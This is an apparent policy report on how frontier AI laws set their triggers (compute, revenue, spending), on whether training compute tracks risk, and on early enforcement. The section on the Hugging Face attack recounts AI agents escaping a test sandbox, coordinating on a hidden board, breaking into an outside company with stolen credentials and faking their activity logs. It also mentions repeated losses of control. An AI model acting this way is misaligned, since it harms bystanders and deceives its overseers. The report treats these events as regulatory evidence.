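How many companies and models a rule covers depends on its *trigger*, the measurement that brings a company under the law. Much of the argument about triggers comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so has money at stake. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make the firm's case that legislators who want to spare startups should base the trigger on revenue instead of compute or training cost.

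Appenzeller and Perault object to using training cost because nobody can say reliably what a model cost. If Developer A spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that Developer B spent $40 million to pre-train, regulators would have to decide whether A's cost is $10 million or $50 million, and A may not know what B spent. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made one small model by training Meta's Llama on the outputs of its own larger model. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that this last step cost under $1,000, but that the research behind it at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. They also estimate that as much as 90% of the true cost of developing a model comes before the final run, in experiments and failed attempts. These are an investor's estimates, not audited figures, but the accounting problem affects any rule that adds up costs across companies.

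They complain that compute thresholds become outdated. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller calls any fixed number "just a time bomb", because the fastest AI chips became about a thousand times faster in ten years and a hobbyist will one day be able to train a model over the threshold at home. That day is a long way off. By the Commission's assumptions, one H100 would need about 6,400 years to perform 10^26 operations, and a chip a thousand times faster would still need more than six years. According to the forecasts above, ordinary growth in company spending will put dozens of models over the threshold well before then.

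Appenzeller and Perault argue that revenue is easier to verify and shows that people are using the product. A company with large revenue can also afford lawyers. But it is hard to decide where to set the threshold. Appenzeller and Perault suggest borrowing from earlier technology bills, one of which had a $550 billion cutoff, and they mention a Texas proposal with a $100 billion line. If applied to annual revenue, the $550 billion cutoff would exempt every company whose main business is AI. A Colorado proposal set the line at $5 million, which many startups pass early. a16z concedes that thresholds in between are also awkward. One company with few employees reached an annual revenue rate of $500 million in about 15 months, enough to put it in the same revenue class as Google under California's law.

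In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments submitted on that report a month before a16z's article, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to any test of the developer's size, because they want a threshold to identify models that could be dangerous. This is their main disagreement with a16z, which wants a threshold to identify companies able to handle the paperwork. A company can have a dangerous model and no revenue, particularly if it gives the model away, and a rule based only on revenue would miss it until its products sold well.

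Arnold and Bernardo judge a trigger by whether it follows risk, resists evasion, gives firms a clear answer and adapts over time. They rate training compute well on the first three, though how closely it follows risk is a separate question, and they accept that it adapts badly. To address this, they would have the law require a named body with enough expertise to review the rule on a fixed schedule, and include a purpose clause that stops the body from extending the rule to ordinary chatbots. They would protect small firms separately, through exemptions or lighter duties. They also point out that a threshold can become too high if new techniques make smaller models dangerous, or too low if larger models become routine. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise its thresholds but not lower them would correct only thresholds that are too low.

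A test based on AI spending, such as the $1 billion a year that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, doesn't require assigning costs to individual models. But a fixed spending threshold becomes outdated, just as a fixed compute threshold does. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The law would also have to count rented computers. Some of the five largest frontier developers rely mainly on rented capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so a test of how many chips a company owns could miss them.

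The last option is a threshold that moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator looks up the largest existing model every three months, then applies extra duties to any new model at least a tenth as large. The number of covered models would stay roughly constant if their assumption about concentration holds. However, a model could fall out of the rule because a competitor trained a bigger one, without becoming any safer. That makes sense if a model is dangerous because it is ahead of everyone else's defences, but much less sense if the danger comes from what a model of a given size can do. Kumar and Manning leave that question open. Developers would also have to know the size of their competitors' models. Epoch's estimates show that this is often secret, so the regulator would need to publish the current threshold.

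### One startup under eight triggers

A hypothetical startup shows how much the choice matters. It has 40 employees and $30 million in annual revenue, and it has trained one model from scratch with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. By the Commission's formula, that takes about 22.5 million hours on H100 chips, or $45 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. If a16z's 90% estimate holds, the whole project cost $450 million. In this example, the startup spent all of it in one year, and the largest model anyone has trained used 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

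| Trigger | Line | The startup's figure | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, as in the AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Training compute, as in the state laws | 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| Cost of the final training run | $100 million | $45 million | No |
| Cost including experiments and failed runs | $100 million | $450 million | Yes |
| Annual revenue, as in California's stricter tier | $500 million | $30 million | No |
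| Annual revenue, as in the Colorado proposal | $5 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Annual AI spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose | $1 billion | $450 million | No |
| A tenth of the largest run | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 | No |

Where a threshold is set often matters more than what it measures. The table includes two thresholds each for compute, training cost and revenue, and in each pair one covers the company and the other does not. Legislators who agree that a law should use compute may still disagree about whether it should cover this company.

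A company can also meet these tests at different times. If the startup's coding assistant became popular and its revenue rose to $600 million the next year, it would pass California's revenue test without training a new model and perhaps with the same 40 people. SB 53 would still not apply, because it also requires a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Combining the two tests exempts successful firms that build on modest models and keeps the stricter duties off small laboratories with one large model.

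### The dispute over a 10^25 FLOP bill

In October 2026, the compute threshold became a matter of public dispute when the investor David Sacks objected on X to a safety bill circulating in Congress, which he said Anthropic had written. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the draft would classify models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

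The 10^25 FLOP threshold is low. Epoch estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, used about 46 times as much compute. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about half of the models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 will be below 10^26.

The claim that the rule would cover "most of Silicon Valley" is much harder to support, at least for companies that train their own models. At 2.75 models per developer, even the highest model count in Kumar and Manning's range for 2028 would mean about 110 companies worldwide. Five of the twelve developers on Epoch's current list are not American. Adding a revenue or spending test to the compute threshold would reduce the number of companies further.

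The prediction becomes plausible if the draft counts the compute a company inherits from a model it fine-tunes, as the FRONTIER Act does on one reading. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so every startup that fine-tunes it would cross a 10^25 FLOP threshold. A clear rule such as the Commission's one-third test may therefore help small firms more than a higher threshold.

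## Whether training compute still identifies the risky models

The choice between a 10^25 and a 10^26 FLOP threshold matters only if training compute identifies the models that could do serious harm. Upstream control assumes that dangerous abilities appear first in very large training runs, and that they appear mostly there. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 support the first assumption better than the second. Companies with enormous computing budgets still lead, but others reach similar benchmark scores within months, sometimes with training runs below both thresholds.

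### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best measure regulators have for choosing which models to examine. They start from *scaling laws*, the pattern in past training runs that a model's prediction errors fall at a fairly steady rate as its developer uses more compute. A model with fewer errors usually does better at useful tasks. A more capable model can also be riskier, because criminals can do more with it and more people come to depend on it.

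Compute is also a practical measure, since a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud host can verify it. Training cost rises roughly in proportion to compute, so a high threshold spares firms with small budgets. Developers gain little by using less compute to avoid the rule, since the same method will then produce a weaker model.

The link from compute to risk is loose, however, because compute predicts errors, errors predict abilities, and abilities predict risk. If each step had a hypothetical correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between them would be only about 0.5. Risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well society can defend itself.

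Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should trigger inexpensive duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, and the test results should then decide which costly safeguards the developer must adopt. They compare this with US pollution control, where the Environmental Protection Agency does a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Compute could also trigger precautions that have to start early, such as protecting the weights from theft, if the developer may drop them once tests show they are unnecessary.

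They think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. Rules on hiring discrimination should depend on how AI is used, and copyright rules should cover every general-purpose model. They are also unsure about specialised biology tools, which need about a hundredth as much compute as general models and depend more on data quality.

Several trends are making a filter based on training compute more likely to miss dangerous models, which nobody would then have to test. That mistake is worse than catching a harmless model, which makes the developer pay for some unnecessary tests.

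### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites a fall of about threefold a year in the compute needed to reach a given score on demanding benchmarks:

compute needed after t years = compute needed now ÷ 3^t

At that rate, an ability that first takes 10^26 FLOP would take less than 10^25 after about two years and a month, and would fall below the EU threshold as well as the American ones. Heim and Koessler also report that the compute a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. Together, the two trends cut the cost of a given ability roughly fourfold a year. If both continued, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.4 million in three years.

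Sudden improvements can have a larger effect than these averages suggest. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Continuing that pattern would have required 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is about a fifteenth of that.

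Until recently, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, the shorter stages that follow it. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use more post-training compute productively, mainly by teaching models to reason at length before answering. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same overall performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget, cutting the total by a factor of about nine. Epoch warns that the estimate rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

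Epoch's data on individual models show how far training compute and ability have diverged. The scores below come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Release | Weights | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 | Yes | No |
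| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, roughly tied with GPT-5 on about an eleventh of the compute, and with Grok 4 on about an eighty-sixth. The three scores' margins of error overlap. Kimi also scored 22 points above GPT-4 with less than a third of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but Kimi would still have used less compute than GPT-5 unless the GPT-5 estimate is more than ten times too high. Seven other open-weight models in the same data, released between May and December 2025, used between 4.0 × 10^24 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. None of them would be presumed to pose systemic risk under the AI Act, although the European Commission could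 still designate them as systemic-risk models.

These scores measure general ability, and developers can raise them by training models for public tests. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the thresholds miss capable models, but weaker evidence that they miss dangerous ones.

Some evidence also favours the thresholds, since more compute still produces more capable models when the training method is held fixed. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, estimated this relationship from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5, with about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, performed about as well as that relationship predicts, or better. Epoch also expected the compute savings from post-training to run out. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training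 compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and any further increase would raise the total substantially. In September 2025, Epoch forecast that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute, partly because later stages usually added about 1% to the total. That reason no longer holds if post-training uses as much compute as pre-training. The AI Act's Recital 111 counts both, so the European definition should account for this growth better.

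Efficiency gains are a strong argument against a fixed compute threshold for each model, but a weaker one against regulating frontier companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even as the final training run got smaller. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Measuring only GPT-5's final run would have made OpenAI appear to be slowing down.

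### Ability borrowed from other models, and ability bought at the time of use

Distillation makes it hard to say how much compute a model took. Suppose a larger model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in training, and a smaller one learned from its outputs in a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model is at half the EU threshold if only its own run counts, but at more than fifty times the threshold if the larger model's training counts too.

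The AI Act's recital counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. Epoch raises the harder question of whether to count the compute used to train the larger model too. If so, many small firms that train models on a leading model's outputs would have its compute added to their own and fall under frontier rules, much as a startup that fine-tunes Llama could under one reading of the FRONTIER Act. Without that rule, a developer could move ability into a model that no compute-based rule covers. The factor of a hundred in this example is the difference between the two ways of counting, and doesn't measure how much ability passes from one model to the other. Distillation therefore weakens model-by-model thresholds by an uncertain amount.

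Developers and users can also get better results by using more compute for each answer, for instance by letting the model reason for longer or make several attempts. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute per answer. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative rather than measured. The AI Act, the American executive order of 2023 (since revoked) and the British code of practice in his comparison all exclude the compute used for answers from their thresholds.

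Ansari's weaker claim, that training compute alone cannot show what a model can do, is well supported. His conclusion that training compute no longer determines ability at the frontier goes too far, given the Llama results, if it means that training compute has stopped mattering. To judge what a model can do, a regulator needs to know both its training compute and how much compute its users can devote to it.

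This strengthens the case for rules on whoever runs the model, but by less than a hundredfold saving suggests, because every answer needs the extra compute again. A person with one computer at home cannot work at the scale of a company with thousands of chips. Heavy use on a commercial host should also be easier to spot than a brief round of fine-tuning. Both limits will weaken as costs fall.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

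Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the ECI, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and seven points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it has widened slightly since October 2025.

Open models lag further behind in some fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and a September test of visual and spatial reasoning found about seven. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares them with private benchmarks. Correcting Epoch's average by that factor would give nearly eight months. The newsletter Interconnects raises similar doubts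 about another popular index, and predicts that open models will stay close behind mainly in coding.

A lag of four to eight months between frontier and open-weight models limits what a rule for frontier developers can achieve. Such a rule might make a company hold back a model because tests show that it can attack computer networks. If an open-weight developer reaches the same ability seven months later with a training run below the compute threshold, no compute-based rule will require it to run the same tests. This sequence is plausible because Kimi K2.5 reached GPT-5's general level in less than six months, though the lag for any particular dangerous ability could be much longer.

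If testing a frontier model reveals a danger, software companies can still use those months to fix weaknesses before attackers have a comparable tool. The warning is worth less where defences take years to build. The lag therefore makes upstream testing useful as an early warning but upstream safeguards a poor long-term barrier.

Publishing a model's weights weakens a rule on its developer even when the rule covers the model, because the developer can no longer monitor users, block them or fix every copy. Later modification can raise the model's capability or weaken its safeguards, so the developer's tests may not apply to the version that causes harm. The rule stays effective only for duties the developer carries out before release, such as testing the model and deciding whether to publish it.

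A legislature may not be able to impose even those duties if the developer is abroad. Chinese companies made Kimi K2.5 and six of the seven other open-weight models mentioned with it above, and OpenAI made the seventh.

### Ways to repair the rule

The simplest fix is to update the threshold, but regulators would have reasons to move it in either direction. A lower threshold would keep covering models with the same abilities, while a higher one would spare small firms as chips get cheaper. The EU figure dates from 2023. Lowering it threefold a year for three years would give about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, close to a level that several hundred models had already exceeded. Setting it at a tenth of the largest run in the table would give 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 135 times as high.

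*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in the newsletter *Hyperdimensional* in 2024, argues that a rising threshold would cover only the largest companies, which already test their models heavily, while a fixed one would eventually cover much of the industry. The objection to a rising threshold depends on voluntary testing being good enough, which a legislature might reasonably doubt.

The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts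 and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the existing threshold in the coming months.

Regulators could instead test what models can do. Tests measure something closer to risk than compute, but Heim and Koessler point out that failing to find an ability doesn't prove that a model lacks it, and that a company could choose easy tests or train a model to do badly on purpose. Regulators also couldn't test a model until training had at least begun. Because testing every new model would be expensive, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in 2024, defends compute as the first of two stages. Regulators would test only models above the threshold, then base any restrictions on the results.

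The weakness of this plan is that a model like Kimi K2.5 would never reach the second stage. *Transformer* suggests adding other ways to trigger testing, such as cost, the compute used in later training or in answering prompts, or ability similar to that of models above the threshold. The ability trigger would catch Kimi K2.5 if general benchmarks were the measure. A regulator could use cheap public scores for that check and keep the expensive tests for models that do well.

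Regulating companies instead of individual models avoids many of the problems with measuring a model's training compute. *Hyperdimensional* notes that firms want to cut compute even without a law because it is a cost, whereas banks that face stricter rules because of their size still want to grow. This supports the entity-based rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, although *Hyperdimensional* would keep compute as a measure only for reporting. A spending test would still have covered OpenAI when it used a smaller training run for GPT-5, because its research budget was rising. Such a test would miss companies that build strong models cheaply, and the lag between open-weight models and the frontier suggests that several companies are close behind.

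The remaining option is to add duties that apply when someone runs the model, whatever its training compute. These duties are useful only if a regulator can check that companies follow them.

### What a regulator could verify

Ansari sorted 20 ways of governing AI at the time of use into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated how close each was to practical use. He relied on company documentation as it stood in May 2026, mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's cloud service, with a lighter survey of Amazon's. Commercial products already existed for 15 of the 20 methods. A second person re-rated seven of them, agreed exactly on five and rated the other two one step more cautiously. The ratings are a useful inventory, but they rest mostly on his own reading of what companies say about their products, and he did not test whether the products work.

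He judges that a national regulator could require seven of these methods directly:

- records of how much computing each request uses
- accounts that identify the customer and make requests traceable
- control over who may use a model
- filters on its outputs
- limits on where requests may run
- limits on how many requests a customer may make
- a means of suspending a customer or a model

Providers already measure usage to bill for it, so a regulator could require them to report the compute used to answer queries, which would close part of the gap left by thresholds that count only training compute. Usage records show how much compute a customer used, but not whether the purpose was harmful. A regulator could also check whether a provider had suspended a customer, but it would have to rely on the provider to report honestly what happened on its servers.

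Capability tests are harder to verify. Companies can easily report their tests and results, but Ansari found no provider that offered independently checkable proof of them. A regulator would have to repeat the tests itself or send someone it trusts. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year would mean about two models per staff member. Open-weight models are easier to examine in one respect, because the regulator can download them without the developer's permission.

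A test is also of little use if the provider later serves a different model. Secure hardware could let a provider prove which model produced an answer, and Ansari expects this to reach ordinary services in about two to three years. Until then, a regulator cannot easily confirm that a provider is serving the model that was tested.

A simple duty to filter outputs can cover very different arrangements. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, OpenAI offers a free one that customers must call separately, and Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers. Google lets customers adjust how strictly it filters several categories of content. If a law required "output filtering" without saying which kind, a company might comply by offering a filter that the customer never switches on.

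The methods also work less well against more capable users. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 adequate against a user with few skills or resources, six against a moderately capable one and three against a highly capable one. None is adequate against a state that runs the model on its own machines.

Duties on commercial providers are a compromise between upstream and downstream control. They are downstream because they apply after training, but a few large providers serve many of the firms and people using frontier models. A regulator could therefore cover much of that use without inspecting every user, such as each clinic. One drawback is reduced privacy, and Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications.

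This approach fails when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer. No provider records the requests, filters the answers or can cut off the user, so none of the seven methods gives a regulator anything to check. Ansari's fallback is controlling the chips, which would have to work on hardware people have already bought.

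## How enforcement against frontier developers has gone

The first American requirement aimed at large training runs lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Any reports companies filed were not made public, so there is little public evidence of whether the requirement worked. A new president could end the requirement easily because Congress had never enacted it.

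### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53 is harder to repeal, but it has also left little public record, partly by design. Large developers post their safety frameworks online, but incident reports and quarterly risk summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and the copies sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted. The state must publish its first anonymised summaries in 2027, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many reports, if any, companies filed in 2026.

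Legislators did not know much more. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, gives the fullest defence of SB 53. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but they leave people exposed if they wait. The law tries to ease that dilemma by having companies disclose evidence and government bodies check it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues 2025) proposed this division of labour before the law existed. A year on, the Carnegie report still lists much of the checking as work to be done. California needs stronger means of evaluating models and must make sure that enough information about serious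 incidents reaches the government.

That is a reasonable defence of a young law, but critics had predicted the gap. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objected that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

The frameworks have a different weakness, since the state enforces only what each company has promised. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger points. Competition is a likelier cause than SB 53, but the law did nothing to prevent these changes.

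### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could break into computer systems, with the filters that normally stop them from attempting cyberattacks switched off. The models ran in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's internal computers to one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.

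At least one of the models was already public, and another was unreleased. About 1,200 agents, copies of a model that work on their own, found a hidden message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the August hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

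Hugging Face, a model repository with no duties under any frontier law, detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16. Days after Hugging Face stopped the attack, OpenAI connected it to its own test, which it announced on July 21.

The frontier laws barely applied. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out what counts as a critical incident:

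- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls

Nobody died or was hurt. The law's clause on deception comes closest to applying, because the research group METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, though, according to KQED. That exclusion makes sense for a test meant to provoke deception, but this one was meant to measure hacking, and it harmed a company that had never agreed to take part.

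Older laws also fit the case poorly. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so that duty would fall on the victim, Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. But that law generally punishes people who break in knowingly, and nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face.

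Senator Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Its yearly outside audits might have exposed weak monitoring. But OpenAI did not know about the flaw in its sandbox, and an auditor could easily have missed it too.

### Investigations and a lawsuit

Authorities have used their general powers to investigate frontier developers. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI in early August to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena around October 1, announced in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission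 also has an industry-wide investigation open, a type that can take years, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026).

OpenAI also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. It limited their review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, so their report provides good evidence about the agents but hardly any about the company.

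Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, making California the first state to do so over the attacks. His two claims, both based on older law, are that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, and that it created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

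According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 for each defendant, a fifth of the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A court might count differently, for instance by the number of people misled, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

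California's complaint against OpenAI, quoted in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, accuses the company of answering the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has briefed the attorney general's office repeatedly, published a detailed technical report and notified the organisations affected, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on these claims.

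Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who worked on the 2025 California report, told Myrow that pre-trial discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of it private.

### The European requests

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to use enforcement powers written for model developers. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. It sent its first requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24.

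More than 30 of the requests went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks about compliance. An official can check whether a summary exists by looking at the company's website, and having few companies to check makes this practical.

The other requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Euronews reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Euronews linked the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. This is a modest gain over California,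 where the emergency office had no incident report to question.

It is less clear whether companies must answer the requests. Mondaq describes them as formal and legally binding. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and under the rules for some AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request but can be fined for answering falsely. For general-purpose models, the Act lets the Commission require the documents it needs to judge compliance.

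Legal experts also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly governs models offered in Europe, and this harm arose inside a company's own tests. The Commission's position would be weaker still if every model involved had been a prototype. The Commission does not appear to have issued a fine or corrective order by early December.

The Commission is trying to depend less on what companies tell it. It is building secure test environments so that it can examine advanced models directly, according to the German trade site etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel the Commission has opened for people who work with model developers, and another for firms that build products on someone else's model and suspect the developer of breaking the rules. The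 second channel gives downstream developers a role in enforcement without placing a new duty on them. A bystander, as Hugging Face was in July, qualifies for neither channel, and the general complaints form excludes the rules for general-purpose models.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

The fastest intervention used an export law. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, whose reporters saw the letter. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models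 off for everyone that night.

Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week, with safeguards to stop it from doing certain cybersecurity work. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around those safeguards. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* cites reports that another American company had raised the alarm. After talks with officials, Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26. By July 1, 19 days after the letter, the department had lifted the controls and Anthropic was restoring access. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) notes that the department never explained the controls.

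A single letter to Anthropic led it to withdraw a product from customers worldwide within hours. No rule spread over thousands of deployers could work that fast. The letter worked because Anthropic kept the weights and could refuse requests. The same letter to the developer of an open-weight model would have left every downloaded copy running. Much of the disruption fell on companies further down the supply chain. Businesses that had built Fable into their own software lost it whether or not they had foreign staff, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* noted.

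The legal basis was new because Commerce treated the model itself as a controlled item and treated letting someone use it as an export. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. In the same month, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release, and informal negotiations ended that restriction as well.

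Publishing the reasons for the restrictions might have told attackers how to get past the safeguards, but Commerce could have explained itself afterwards. According to Zafar's article, the restrictions came after the Pentagon had flagged Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Without a stated reason, outsiders cannot tell whether that dispute played any part. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would be narrower, because an order would need a finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after a set time, whereas Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice".

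### Capture and dependence

*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A few large, well-informed firms can organise more easily than thousands of small ones, so capture is a particular worry for upstream control.

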